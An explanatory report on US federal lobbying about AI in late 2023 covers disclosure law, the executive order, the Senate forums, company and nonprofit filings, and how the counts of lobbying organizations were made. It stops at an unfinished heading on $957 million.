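# US federal lobbying on AI, October to December 2023

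## The disclosure law and the policy events of the quarter

About 450 organizations lobbied the US federal government on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023, up from about 160 in 2022, according to OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics. The public records behind that count show who lobbied much more clearly than what the lobbyists asked for or how much the work cost.

Much of the AI policy activity of 2023 took place in the fourth reporting quarter, from 1 October to 31 December. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI on 30 October. The Senate held eight of its nine AI Insight Forums, which were closed meetings between senators and invited speakers. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, registered its first federal lobbyists. Most public information about the lobbying around these events comes from forms that lobbyists must file with Congress under the Lobbying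 Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA). These forms are easy to misread without the law's definitions.

### Who has to register, and when

The LDA's definition of a lobbyist excludes many people who try to influence the government. Under the U.S. Code (2021), a lobbyist is someone whom a client pays for services that include more than one "lobbying contact", and who spends at least 20 percent of the time worked for that client on "lobbying activities" over a three-month period. A lobbying contact is a spoken or written communication with a covered official, on the client's behalf, about legislation, a regulation, an executive order, a federal program or contract, or a nomination that needs Senate confirmation. Lobbying activities include these contacts and the research and planning behind them.

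The same person has to meet both halves of the test. *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), from the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers on one account. One talks to officials but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying. The other spends 25 percent of his time for the client on lobbying but never contacts officials. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register, even if its lobbying income from the client is above the threshold.

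Whether a communication counts as a lobbying contact also depends on who receives it. In Congress, covered officials include members, their staff, and the staff of committees and party leaders. The executive branch list is much narrower: the President and Vice President, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, the top ranks of the agencies, generals and admirals, and political appointees known as Schedule C employees. Career civil servants mostly fall outside it. A company could therefore talk with a career scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for AI, without making a lobbying contact.

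Registration also depends on a money threshold, which secondary pages often get wrong. In 2023, a lobbying firm did not have to register for a client that paid it $3,000 or less for lobbying in a quarter, and an organization with in-house lobbyists did not have to register if it spent $14,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter. Both figures come from the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements*. The statute lists the amounts before inflation adjustment ($2,500 and $10,000), while the current guidance lists $3,500 and $16,000, which took effect in January 2025.

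Anyone over these thresholds must file a registration, form LD-1, within 45 days after the client hires the lobbyist to make contacts or the lobbyist makes a second contact, whichever comes first. A lobbying firm files a separate registration for each client. An organization with in-house lobbyists files one registration, as both the registrant (the party that files) and the client (the party the lobbying is for).

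Akin Gump's *Lobbying Registration* (2023) for OpenAI illustrates the delay this allows. Akin Gump, a Washington law and lobbying firm, gave 21 November 2023 as the effective date and signed the form 31 days later, on 22 December, well before the 45-day deadline of 5 January. During those 31 days, the Senate held its last three AI forums, and nobody could have learned from the public register that OpenAI had outside lobbyists. The form described their business in one line, as "Legislation and regulation related to artificial intelligence."

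A lobbyist who joins an existing registration can go undisclosed for longer, because the firm adds the name only in its next quarterly report. Someone who started on 1 October 2023 might not have been named until 22 January 2024, nearly four months later. The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House acknowledge this delay and regard it as legitimate.

### What the forms record

After registering, the registrant files a quarterly report, form LD-2, for each client. It is due 20 days after the quarter ends. 20 January 2024 was a Saturday, so reports for the last quarter of 2023 were due on Monday 22 January. The main fields are:

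- the quarter's total income from the client (for a lobbying firm) or total lobbying expenses (for an organization with in-house lobbyists)
- general issue areas, chosen from a fixed list of codes
- specific lobbying issues, a free-text field for topics, bill numbers and executive actions
- the houses of Congress and the federal agencies contacted
- the lobbyists who worked on each issue area, with the government posts that any new ones held in the previous 20 years
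- the interest of any foreign entity with a stake in the issue

The list has no code for AI. Akin Gump used the codes for the computer industry, consumer safety, and science and technology. Anyone looking for AI lobbying has to search the free text, which varies a lot in quality. Some registrants have entered only a bill number. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House call this inadequate because the client may care about only one clause of a long bill.

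The most important omission from the reports is the position the lobbyists took. A company that wants the government to license AI models and one that opposes licensing can file identical reports. Registrants also do not have to date their contacts or name the officials they spoke to, and can just list "Senate". Readers therefore cannot tell from a report for this quarter whether a conversation took place before or after Biden signed the executive order.

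The reports also do not split the money by issue. A bank that spends $500,000 in a quarter on ten subjects, including AI, reports only the $500,000 total. Registrants round to the nearest $10,000, so a firm that earned $5,700 reports $10,000, and below $5,000 they give no figure. In-house totals include fees paid to outside firms, which those firms also report as income, so adding the two counts those fees twice. Some organizations may use the tax code's definition of lobbying instead of the LDA's. That definition includes state lobbying and appeals to the general public, so their totals are not comparable with those of other organizations.

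A chief executive who flies to Washington for a few meetings usually falls short of the 20 percent test, in which case the company does not list the executive as a lobbyist. If the company is registered, though, it must include the plane ticket and a share of the executive's salary in its total lobbying expenses.

### Communications that do not count

The U.S. Code lists 19 kinds of communication that are not lobbying contacts. Several were common channels for AI policy in late 2023:

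- testimony to a congressional committee, subcommittee or task force, including written testimony for the hearing record
- written comments in a public proceeding, and replies to a request for comment in the Federal Register, the government's official journal
- written answers to an official's request for specific information
- speeches, articles and other material open to the public
- participation in a federal advisory committee
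- a request for a meeting, if it includes no attempt to influence the official

Under these exemptions, neither the comments submitted to the Copyright Office's inquiry on AI and copyright nor the testimony at congressional hearings on AI counts as a lobbying contact. The inquiry received more than 10,300 comments, according to Inside Global Tech (2024), a blog of the law firm Covington & Burling. The December newsletter from Akin (2023), the firm that had just taken on OpenAI as a client, lists at least seven congressional hearings on AI between 14 November and 13 December.

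This loophole is smaller than it might seem because most of the material is public and includes policy positions, which the lobbying reports do not. Preparing it can also count as lobbying activity if the work supports later contacts. But someone who worked only through these channels would not appear in the LDA records.

### How far the filings can be trusted

Each year the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, checks a sample of filings. For *2023 Lobbying Disclosure* (2024), it drew a stratified random sample of 98 quarterly reports and asked the filers for supporting documents. The sample represented 64,790 reports that covered July 2022 to June 2023 and showed at least $5,000 of lobbying.

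Most filers complied reasonably well. Of 3,897 new registrations, 94 percent had a matching first quarterly report. GAO estimated that filers could document the income or expenses in 97 percent of reports, but that 16 percent of reports had rounding errors and 7 percent gave an amount that was off by more than $10,000. Filers did worst at disclosing former government jobs. In 23 percent of reports, at least one listed lobbyist had not properly disclosed such a job on earlier filings. Because the sample was small, the estimates have a margin of error of up to 12 percentage points.

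The filings in that sample stopped at June 2023, three months before the quarter began. GAO's *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025) covers July 2023 to June 2024, which includes the quarter, and its results are similar. 97 percent of new registrants filed their first report, and 93 percent of filers could document their income or expenses. Lobbyists' former jobs were again missing or incomplete, in 21 percent of reports, so the filings can give only a minimum count of AI lobbyists who once worked in government.

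In its 2023 audit, GAO asked lobbyists for proof of the amounts, the lobbyists' names, the offices contacted and the general issue codes. It did not ask for proof of what they wrote in the free-text field, the only place where AI would appear. Congress also does not require GAO to look for lobbyists who never registered, or to check whether the reports cover all the lobbying that took place. Enforcement is also slow. Between 2014 and 2023, congressional officers referred 3,622 cases of failure to meet the quarterly reporting rules to the US Attorney's Office in Washington, and about 74 percent of them were still pending in January 2024.

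### Executive Order 14110

The order gave lobbyists many things to work on. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages in the Federal Register, and much of it instructs agencies to act by set dates. According to *AI State of Play* (2024), an outlook from the Washington lobbying firm Williams & Jensen, the deadlines ran from November 2023 to early 2025. Biden required the agencies to act but often left them to decide the details, which lobbyists usually work on.

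The part of the order that mattered most to AI developers concerned "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require their developers to report to the government. According to the tracking site LegisTrack, companies had to report on the training of the models, who owned the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful behavior out of a model. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) adds that the order put requirements on large computing clusters and some cloud services. The initial cutoff for most models was 10^26 computing operations in training, but Commerce could change it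 and thereby change which companies had to report.

NIST had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to produce guidelines for safe AI development and for red-teaming. It asked for public input during the quarter, with comments due on 2 February. The Energy Department had the same deadline to plan and build tools and testbeds for evaluating models.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 150 days, until 28 March 2024, to issue rules for agencies' own use of AI, and it published a draft soon after Biden signed the executive order. Companies that sell software to the government had an obvious interest in that draft. At a House hearing on 6 December, Representative Nancy Mace doubted that agencies would keep to the timetable, Akin reported.

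The executive order gave the Department of Health and Human Services a year to write a strategy for regulating AI in drug development, and it also gave assignments to the Transportation and Treasury departments. Drug makers, carmakers and banks therefore had reasons to lobby on AI, along with technology companies.

President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025 through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

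### The AI Insight Forums

Congress had more than 30 AI bills before it by early January 2024, but none looked likely to advance soon. The Senate's main effort was a series of nine forums, which Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, convened with Senators Martin Heinrich, Todd Young and Mike Rounds. Schumer had argued that traditional committee hearings were not enough for a subject like AI. The guests came from technology companies, trade associations, unions, universities, civil society groups and the arts. The first forum, an introduction, took place on 13 September. The other eight took place during the quarter, and Williams & Jensen summarize what each covered.

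| Date (2023) | Forum | Subjects included |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October | 2. Innovation | research funding, open-source models, access to government data |
| 1 November | 3. Workforce | how AI will change jobs, industry by industry |
| 1 November | 4. High-impact AI | discrimination, facial recognition, hiring, housing, health care |
| 8 November | 5. Democracy and elections | watermarks on AI-generated content, uses of AI in elections |
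| 8 November | 6. Privacy and liability | privacy law, who pays for harm caused by AI |
| 29 November | 7. Transparency and intellectual property | explainable models, copyright |
| 6 December | 8. Risk and "doomsday scenarios" | long-term risks and how to reduce them |
| 6 December | 9. National security | competition with China, military uses |

The meetings were closed, but Schumer's office published written statements from the speakers. These statements show what the attendees wanted, which the lobbying forms omit.

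It is less clear how the LDA applies to a forum than to a hearing. The exemption for testimony covers committees, subcommittees and task forces of Congress, and a forum convened by the majority leader is not obviously any of these. An executive who argued there for or against a bill may well have made a lobbying contact. In practice this would seldom have mattered, because a single contact is not enough to make someone a lobbyist under the act, so the executive could go unnamed in lobbying reports.

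## What the quarter's filings show

### OpenAI

OpenAI reported no lobbying in the first nine months of 2023, according to OpenSecrets' *Federal lobbying on artificial intelligence grows as legislative efforts stall* (2024). By the end of December it had one in-house lobbyist and two outside firms, and their registrations named seven people.

The law firm DLA Piper registered first. *OpenAI registers to lobby* (Oprysko, 2023), published in the newsletter POLITICO Influence, reported that the firm had worked for OpenAI since at least the spring, when it helped chief executive Sam Altman prepare for a Senate hearing. That work alone did not require the firm to register, because testimony is not a lobbying contact. Two of its lobbyists, Tony Samp and Steven Phillips, started lobbying for OpenAI on 2 October. The firm listed their subject as proposals and oversight affecting the "safe development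 and deployment of artificial intelligence technologies."

Chan Park, OpenAI's new head of US policy and partnerships, started lobbying a day later. OpenAI listed the subject of Park's lobbying as AI research and development. Park was previously senior director of congressional affairs at Microsoft, which has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Akin Gump to Lobby in DC on ‘Hard’ Regulation Task* (2023).

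Both registrations became public around the end of the 45 days the law allows. Oprysko reported on 17 November that they were newly filed. By then Biden had signed the executive order, and the Senate had held five of the quarter's eight AI forums. OpenAI's board removed Altman that same day, and the third registrant, Akin Gump, began work four days later, during the upheaval.

| Lobbyist | Registrant | Earlier government posts |
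|---|---|---|
| Tony Samp | DLA Piper | aide to Martin Heinrich in the House and later the Senate; aide to Representative Lampson |
| Steven Phillips | DLA Piper | none listed |
| Chan Park | OpenAI | attorney on the Senate Judiciary Committee |
| Reginald Babin | Akin Gump | counsel and then chief counsel to Chuck Schumer, 2017–22; aide to Representative Richmond |
| Ed Pagano | Akin Gump | White House liaison to the Senate, 2012–14; chief of staff to Senator Leahy, 2005–11 |
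| Casey Higgins | Akin Gump | policy aide and trade counsel to House Speaker Paul Ryan, 2015–19 |
| Hans Rickhoff | Akin Gump | none listed |

The posts in the table come from Akin Gump's registration, ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* and, for Park, Oprysko. OpenAI had hired former aides to Schumer and Heinrich, two of the four senators who convened the AI forums. The filings do not show whether Babin or Samp contacted their old offices. The job titles also leave out some relevant experience. Oprysko describes Samp as the founding director of the Senate's AI Working Group, but ProPublica does not list that post.

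OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying in 2023, according to *AI Lobby Expands*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI reported no lobbying spending before October, so the full amount should fall within this quarter.

### Anthropic and Cohere

Anthropic started lobbying earlier than OpenAI and spent less per quarter. In January 2023 it hired two outside firms, Aquia Group and Tower 19, and paid them $280,000 over the year, according to *Anthropic adds first in-house lobbyist* (Oprysko, 2024). OpenSecrets put Anthropic's spending for the first nine months at $210,000, which leaves about $70,000 for the last three, roughly 25% of OpenAI's total.

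OpenSecrets also reports that Anthropic sought more money for NIST during those nine months, along with passage of the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers access to AI tools and data. Both would expand what the government does on AI without putting direct limits on developers.

Anthropic registered its first in-house lobbyist, Rachel Appleton, in March 2024. She had joined the company the previous fall, having worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Justice Department and the Drug Enforcement Administration. A delay between hiring and registration is legal if the employee does not yet meet the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definition of a lobbyist, but it means the quarter's filings understate the number of people working on Anthropic's relations with Washington.

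Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, spent even less on lobbying. *AI Lobby Expands* reports that it spent $70,000 in all of 2023 and budgeted $120,000 for 2024.

### Microsoft and the other large technology companies

Large technology companies already had big lobbying operations and added AI to the long list of subjects they lobbied on. The biggest of them spent $68 million on lobbying in 2023, about the same as in 2022, according to Axios' *2023 tech lobbying in review* (2024). A company's AI lobbying could therefore grow a lot without a visible change in its total lobbying spending.

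Microsoft was already lobbying on AI at the start of the year. Its *Lobbying Report* (2023) for January to March covers 13 issue areas, with 29 entries under the computer industry alone. One entry is "Issues related to Artificial Intelligence (AI), including Facial Recognition," and another names the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which concerns automated decisions. The rest of the report includes patents, corporate tax, carbon removal and funding for a high-speed railway.

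Chan Park, then still at Microsoft, is listed as a lobbyist for all 13 areas, including the railway, but probably did little lobbying on trains. Large companies often list most of their team under every heading, so a name beside an AI entry is weak evidence that the person worked on AI. This matters for figures such as those in *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen. It counted 81 AI lobbyists for the US Chamber of Commerce in 2023, 64 for the tax software company Intuit, 60 for Microsoft, 42 for the Business Roundtable (an association of chief executives) and 35 for Amazon.

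Microsoft's *Lobbying Report* (2024) for July to September 2024 is much more specific. It is a stand-in for the company's report on the last quarter of 2023, and covers a period three quarters later. Microsoft kept the old line about AI and facial recognition word for word, but added several AI bills from 2023:

- the CREATE AI Act (S. 2714)
- the National AI Commission Act (H.R. 4223)
- the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312)
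- the AI Risk Management Act (S. 3205)

It also added funding for the US AI Safety Institute and, under defense, the Pentagon's policy on AI and its adoption of the technology.

The 2024 report does not show when Microsoft added each item. But OpenSecrets found that the company had lobbied on at least 12 AI bills between January and September 2023, so it had started moving from general wording to named bills before the quarter began. Over the same nine months, Google named four AI bills, and Meta and Amazon named three each. Apple named none and wrote only that it had lobbied on "Issues related to artificial intelligence and safety."

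These differences may reflect how companies fill in the form as much as how hard they lobbied. In its *Lobbying Report* (2023) for July to September, for example, Oracle used the same phrase about AI and machine learning "innovation policy, research, and development" under four issue areas (computers, defense, government and homeland security). It named no AI bill beside the phrase in any of them.

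Spending is an even poorer guide to lobbying on AI. Meta and Amazon spent more on federal lobbying in 2023 than any other company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon, Meta, US Chamber Post Top Lobby Tabs as ’24 Races Brew* (2024). OpenSecrets' *Client Profile* (2024) puts Amazon's total at $19.86 million. This includes $1.28 million from its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, but also $440,000 from the health care provider One Medical, $150,000 from the pharmacy PillPack and $140,000 from the audiobook company Audible. Nobody outside Amazon can tell how much of the total went to lobbying on AI.

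The companies also hired outside lobbying firms. Jeffries Strategies, a small firm, earned $45,000 each from Google and Amazon in the quarter, according to ProPublica's record of the filings. It lobbied for Google on issues including privacy, surveillance law, cybersecurity and children's online safety.

### The trade associations

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, spent $19.08 million in the quarter, according to its report (2024). That is 73 times OpenAI's figure, but the total also covers lobbying on railway safety, drones, small business loans, credit card penalty fees and many other subjects, so it does not show that the Chamber spent more than OpenAI on AI. The Chamber also used the tax code's broader definition of lobbying.

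Bloomberg Law listed AI first among the Chamber's issues, ahead of tax and immigration. But a search for "AI" can easily miss some of the Chamber's relevant work. Its entry for the automotive industry lists draft legislation on "automated vehicle technology" without mentioning AI.

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies, gives a clearer view of the quarter. In its *Lobbying Report* (2024), signed on 22 January, ITI listed 15 issue areas, of which three mention AI:

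- Under consumer issues, "Artificial Intelligence" appears in a list with privacy, encryption and data breaches, followed by S. 3312.
- Under government issues, the last item after a long list of cybersecurity and software bills is "federal government AI issues."
- Under science and technology, ITI named the National AI Commission Act, the CREATE AI Act and the Artificial Intelligence Literacy Act (H.R. 6791).

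ITI's filing did not name Biden's executive order on AI, though it mentioned a "Cyber Executive Order" elsewhere. The phrase "federal government AI issues" may well cover the AI order. ITI reported contacts with the White House and OMB in that area while OMB was working on its rules for agencies. But this is a guess from context. A search for filings that name the order would miss this one.

### The AI bills that recur

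Companies, trade associations and nonprofits often named the same few bills. Only some of these mentions come from the quarter itself, so the table gives the period for each filer. The bills listed for OpenAI come from ProPublica's page on DLA Piper's work, which covers the whole engagement and does not date them.

| Bill | What it would do | Who named it |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3312, Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (John Thune) | make large internet platforms tell users when they use generative AI, and set reporting and testing duties for higher-risk systems | ITI (October–December 2023); OpenAI (undated); Microsoft (July–September 2024) |
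| S. 2714, CREATE AI Act (Martin Heinrich) | create a national research infrastructure with public AI tools and datasets | ITI (October–December 2023); Anthropic (January–September 2023); OpenAI (undated); Microsoft (July–September 2024) |
| H.R. 4223, National AI Commission Act (Ted Lieu) | set up a 20-person commission to advise the government on AI | ITI (October–December 2023); Microsoft and Google (January–September 2023) |
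| S. 2770, Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (Amy Klobuchar) | ban deceptive AI-generated media about candidates for federal office | OpenAI (undated) |
| S. 2691, AI Labeling Act (Brian Schatz) | require a clear and lasting label on AI-generated media | Google, Microsoft, Meta and the US Chamber (January–September 2023) |

Thune introduced S. 3312 in November, so ITI's work on the numbered bill must date from the second half of the quarter, though ITI could have discussed a draft earlier. Few entries can be dated even this precisely.

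The filings only partly support the conclusion that the industry mainly lobbied for subsidies and further study. The CREATE AI Act and the National AI Commission Act would impose no direct duties on companies that build AI, but several companies also named S. 3312 and the AI Labeling Act, which would impose duties. The companies may have wanted to pass, weaken or stop these two bills. OpenSecrets noted that Google, Microsoft and Meta had taken no public position on the labeling bill, although all three had introduced or supported their own ways to label AI content or trace its origin.

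DLA Piper also lobbied for OpenAI on the CREATE AI Act, a bill sponsored by Samp's former boss, Heinrich. There is some evidence outside the filings of what OpenAI wanted, as *AI Lobby Expands* reports that in 2024 the company publicly supported Senate legislation on a national AI research resource and an AI safety institute.

### Smaller filers and other industries

A client can be counted as lobbying on AI after a few thousand dollars of work. Hogan Lovells (2024), a law firm, reported $20,000 for the quarter from Aerospike, which makes software for processing data in real time. One of the firm's lobbyists contacted the House about "AI policy", which the firm filed under health. Another, a former director of legislative affairs at the Commerce Department, had meetings in the Senate about an "upcoming AI Rule", which the firm did not identify. A third, a former senior staff member of the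 House intelligence committee, introduced Aerospike to Senate staff, which may have been most of what the client was paying for.

Many organizations outside the technology industry were already lobbying on AI when the quarter began. OpenSecrets gives these examples from January to September 2023:

- The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) lobbied on six AI bills. One was the Algorithmic Accountability Act, under which the Federal Trade Commission would require companies to assess the effects of algorithms that make decisions about housing, credit and education. The ACLU spent $760,000 on all its lobbying in those months.
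- The American Federation of Teachers and the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees, both unions, lobbied on the AI Labeling Act.
- Harvard, Princeton and Stanford lobbied on the CREATE AI Act. Stanford's AI institute argued that big technology companies dominated AI research and that the bill would help correct this.
- AARP, which represents older Americans, and the National Fair Housing Alliance lobbied on AI and discrimination.

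Groups with opposing interests could lobby on the same bill. The ACLU, Microsoft and the US Chamber all lobbied on the Algorithmic Accountability Act, but it is unclear from the filings whether Microsoft and the Chamber agreed with the ACLU about it. The ACLU had not commented publicly on the bill, but it had called for laws that require audits of algorithms.

### Groups lobbying on catastrophic risk

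Two nonprofits, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety (through its Action Fund), lobbied on the danger that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* (Bordelon, 2024) reports that each spent close to $100,000 in the quarter. Each spent more than Anthropic, which spent roughly $70,000, and their combined spending was fairly close to OpenAI's.

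The Center for AI Policy, whose filings appear under two names, was still lobbying in the fourth quarter. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* shows a team of outside lobbyists with reports for both the third and fourth quarters, which fits Bordelon's spending figure. The team included Mark Williams, a former chief of staff to two members of the House, and a former senior staff member of the Committee on Rules. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc.* lists one lobbyist, Jakub Kraus, and a third-quarter report followed by a termination, which on its own could suggest that the group had stopped lobbying before October.

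The two registrations also show how much the wording depends on who fills in the form. The outside lobbyists registered to work on "Issues related to artificial intelligence and technology." The in-house registration was much more informative: "Support legislation that mitigates catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence." The word "support" is unusual because it reveals a position. Other filings that appear to be from the same group named the AI Labeling Act and the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, a proposal for regulating AI across industries.

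The Center for AI Policy was more specific in public. Bordelon reported that it wanted Congress to make developers liable for severe harms, require permits for high-risk systems and let regulators pause AI projects in an emergency. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose registration took effect on 11 September, described its aim more broadly, as reducing "societal-scale risks from AI," in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #35*.

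Critics told Bordelon that such proposals would make it harder for small companies to compete and distract from present harms such as discrimination and lost jobs. They also pointed to the groups' funders, who have close ties to the AI industry. The groups received money from Open Philanthropy, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances, and Lightspeed Grants, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn backs. The lobbying forms are little help in assessing this criticism, because a registrant has to name an outside funder only if the funder contributes more than $5,000 to the lobbying in a quarter and also takes part in or supervises that lobbying. A foundation that only gives money does not appear.

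## How the count of 450 organizations was made

### The OpenSecrets count

The figure of about 450 comes from OpenSecrets, which searches quarterly lobbying reports for the keywords "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and counts the organizations behind the matching reports. *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall, 2024), a TIME magazine article, gives the exact counts as 158 organizations in 2022 and 451 in 2023, a rise of 185 percent.

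Each organization counts once a year, no matter how many of its reports mention AI. A company with an in-house team and three outside firms produces 16 reports a year, and if all 16 mention AI, it still adds one to the total. The amount of lobbying doesn't affect the count either, so Aerospike, with $20,000 of lobbying in the last quarter, would add as much to the 451 as Microsoft.

The 451 is the total for all of 2023, not just the last quarter. It includes any company that mentioned AI only in its report for January to March. Yearly and quarterly totals can differ substantially. For example, Public Citizen counted 1,117 people who lobbied the White House on AI over the year, but 931 in the last quarter.

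Lobbying on AI probably increased during 2023. The Financial Times found that more than 500 organizations lobbied on AI in the first half of 2025, almost double the 2023 figure, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). If the 2023 figure also covers only the first half of the year, it was a little over 250, and many of the 451 organizations first mentioned AI in the second half.

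Later articles give slightly different OpenSecrets totals for 2023. *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, a 2024 Associated Press story on ABC News, gives 460. TechCrunch gives 459 in *AI startups ramp up federal lobbying efforts* (2024) and 458 in *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025).

The counts most likely differ because of late and amended reports, though none of these articles confirms it. After GAO contacted the filers of 100 reports from the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2024, they amended 23 of them. But most of those amendments changed the offices contacted, and GAO's listed reasons don't include changes to the free text, where AI would appear. OpenSecrets may also have changed which subsidiaries it merges with their parent companies. The difference is at most 2 percent, so either "about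 450" or "about 460" fairly describes the year.

### How many were new

Henshall reports that 334 of the 451 organizations lobbied on AI for the first time in 2023, so 117 had done so before. Since 158 organizations lobbied on AI in 2022, at least 41 of them, about a quarter, either stopped or no longer mentioned AI in their filings. The net increase of 293 does not show this turnover.

The meaning of "for the first time" is unclear. Public Citizen describes the same OpenSecrets finding differently, as more than 330 organizations that lobbied on AI in 2023 but not in 2022. Under that description, a company that lobbied on AI in 2020, stopped, and came back in 2023 would count as new.

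Some organizations had dropped out before 2022 and could have come back. The number of clients in Public Citizen's data fell from 297 in 2020 to 262 in 2021, so at least 35 dropped out. Public Citizen's wording is safer to use because it needs only two years of data. If it is right, exactly 41 organizations from the 2022 group dropped out. If Henshall's wording is right instead, some of the 117 may have lobbied on AI before 2022 but not in 2022, and more than 41 could have dropped out.

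An organization new to AI lobbying may have lobbied on other issues before. The Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund filed their first lobbying reports of any kind in 2023, but Henshall says only that Visa, the drug company GSK and the accounting firm Ernst & Young began to mention AI in their forms. Other newcomers included the labor federation AFL-CIO, the civil rights organization NAACP, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup accelerator Y Combinator.

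### Public Citizen's count

Public Citizen made a separate count from the House of Representatives' database and got higher totals.

| | 2022 | 2023 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSecrets, organizations | 158 | 451 | 293 (185%) |
| Public Citizen, clients | 272 | 566 | 294 (108%) |
| Public Citizen, client–lobbyist relationships | 1,552 | 3,410 | 1,858 (120%) |

Public Citizen's totals are higher mainly because it used more keywords. It searched for "autonomous" and "facial recognition" as well as "artificial intelligence" and "(AI)", then removed false matches. It would therefore count a carmaker that lobbied on autonomous vehicles without mentioning AI, while OpenSecrets would not. Using House records should make little difference, because lobbyists file with both chambers through a single electronic system.

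Public Citizen's count was 114 higher than OpenSecrets' in 2022 and 115 higher in 2023, so the two counts rose by almost the same amount. Public Citizen's percentage increase was smaller because it started from a higher base. The simplest explanation is that a fairly stable group of organizations lobbied on self-driving vehicles or facial recognition without using the term AI, and that almost all the growth came from reports that did use it.

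Some of this agreement must be luck, because neither search would find everything the other finds. Public Citizen's keyword list has "AI" only in parentheses, so a report that mentions just "AI policy", as one entry for Aerospike does, might not match. A search for the bare letters also picks up unrelated terms, such as "AI/AN", which federal health programs use for American Indians and Alaska Natives, and someone has to remove those matches.

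Public Citizen's totals for earlier years were 270 clients in 2019, 297 in 2020, 262 in 2021 and 272 in 2022. The number showed no clear trend over those four years, then doubled in 2023.

Public Citizen's 3,410 "lobbyists" for 2023 are client–lobbyist relationships, so a lobbyist with three AI clients counts three times. The number of people was 2,136, which the higher figure overstates by about 60 percent. The relationships are still useful for measuring how the work grew. There were 5.7 per client in 2022 and 6.0 in 2023, so nearly all of the growth came from additional clients rather than larger teams.

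The breakdown by industry shows how far the subject had spread beyond technology companies:

| Industry | Clients | Client–lobbyist relationships | Relationships per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 99 | 699 | 7.1 |
| Advocacy | 63 | 425 | 6.7 |
| Financial services | 53 | 383 | 7.2 |
| Education | 53 | 156 | 2.9 |
| Transportation | 52 | 285 | 5.5 |
| Media | 43 | 235 | 5.5 |
| Defense and security | 30 | 168 | 5.6 |
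| Health care | 28 | 179 | 6.4 |
| Manufacturing | 28 | 237 | 8.5 |
| Eight other industries | 117 | 643 | 5.5 |
| Total | 566 | 3,410 | 6.0 |

Technology companies made up about 17 percent of the clients (the text of Public Citizen's report gives 16 percent) and 20 percent of the relationships. These shares depend on the search keywords. Transportation companies lobbied heavily on autonomous vehicles, so a search for AI alone would probably find fewer of them and raise the technology share.

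Public Citizen also calculated that 85 percent of the relationships were with corporations or trade groups aligned with them. That figure depends on which groups it judged to be corporate. Advocacy, education, labor, research and government clients account for 700 relationships, or about 21 percent, so Public Citizen must have counted some of them as corporate. It noted that nonprofits can have commercial ties, citing the Mayo Clinic, which has AI partnerships with Google.

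### New lobbying or new wording

A keyword count goes up when organizations start lobbying on AI, but also when they start using the term for issues they already lobbied on. Suppose a bank lobbied on fraud-detection software in 2022 and described it as "financial technology". If it wrote "financial technology, including AI" in 2023, it would be added to the count without having changed its lobbying.

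Much of the 2023 increase probably came from people who were already lobbying. Two congressional staffers told Henshall that they were meeting about as many lobbyists as before, but that AI came up much more often. Two people are a tiny sample of the thousands who work in Congress, but national figures support the same conclusion.

In *Generative Influence*, a later report for Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 1,332 people who lobbied on AI issues in 2022 and 2,210 in 2023, an increase of 878. Over the same period, the total number of federal lobbyists rose by only 250, from 12,663 to 12,913. More than 250 people may have started lobbying, since some replace those who leave each year, but many of the new AI lobbyists had probably lobbied on other subjects before.

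A lobbyist who used to talk to a senator's staff about taxes, and now talks to them about taxes and an AI bill, is doing new work on AI, so the increase was not necessarily mostly relabeling. The staffers said that AI had become a more common topic in meetings, which fits new work better than a change of wording. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, a Washington advisory firm, also told Henshall that Congress had been writing AI bills for a long time, but that the scale was new and was driving much of the activity.

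AI lobbying has become harder to separate from other lobbying since then. The head of the lobbying firm Alpine Group says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* that "there is no such thing as an AI client" because AI is now part of every client's business.

Keyword counts also miss lobbying when a report gives only a bill number or refers to "algorithms" or "automated decisions". Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge that any search for specific phrases will undercount lobbying. Their example is a company that lobbies on data centers but writes "energy infrastructure".

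The OpenSecrets count can show only that the number of organizations mentioning AI in their lobbying reports nearly tripled. The amount of AI lobbying could have grown by less, if many of the newcomers listed AI among many other issues and rarely brought it up, or by more, if the organizations already lobbying on AI in 2022 greatly increased their work.

### The $957 million

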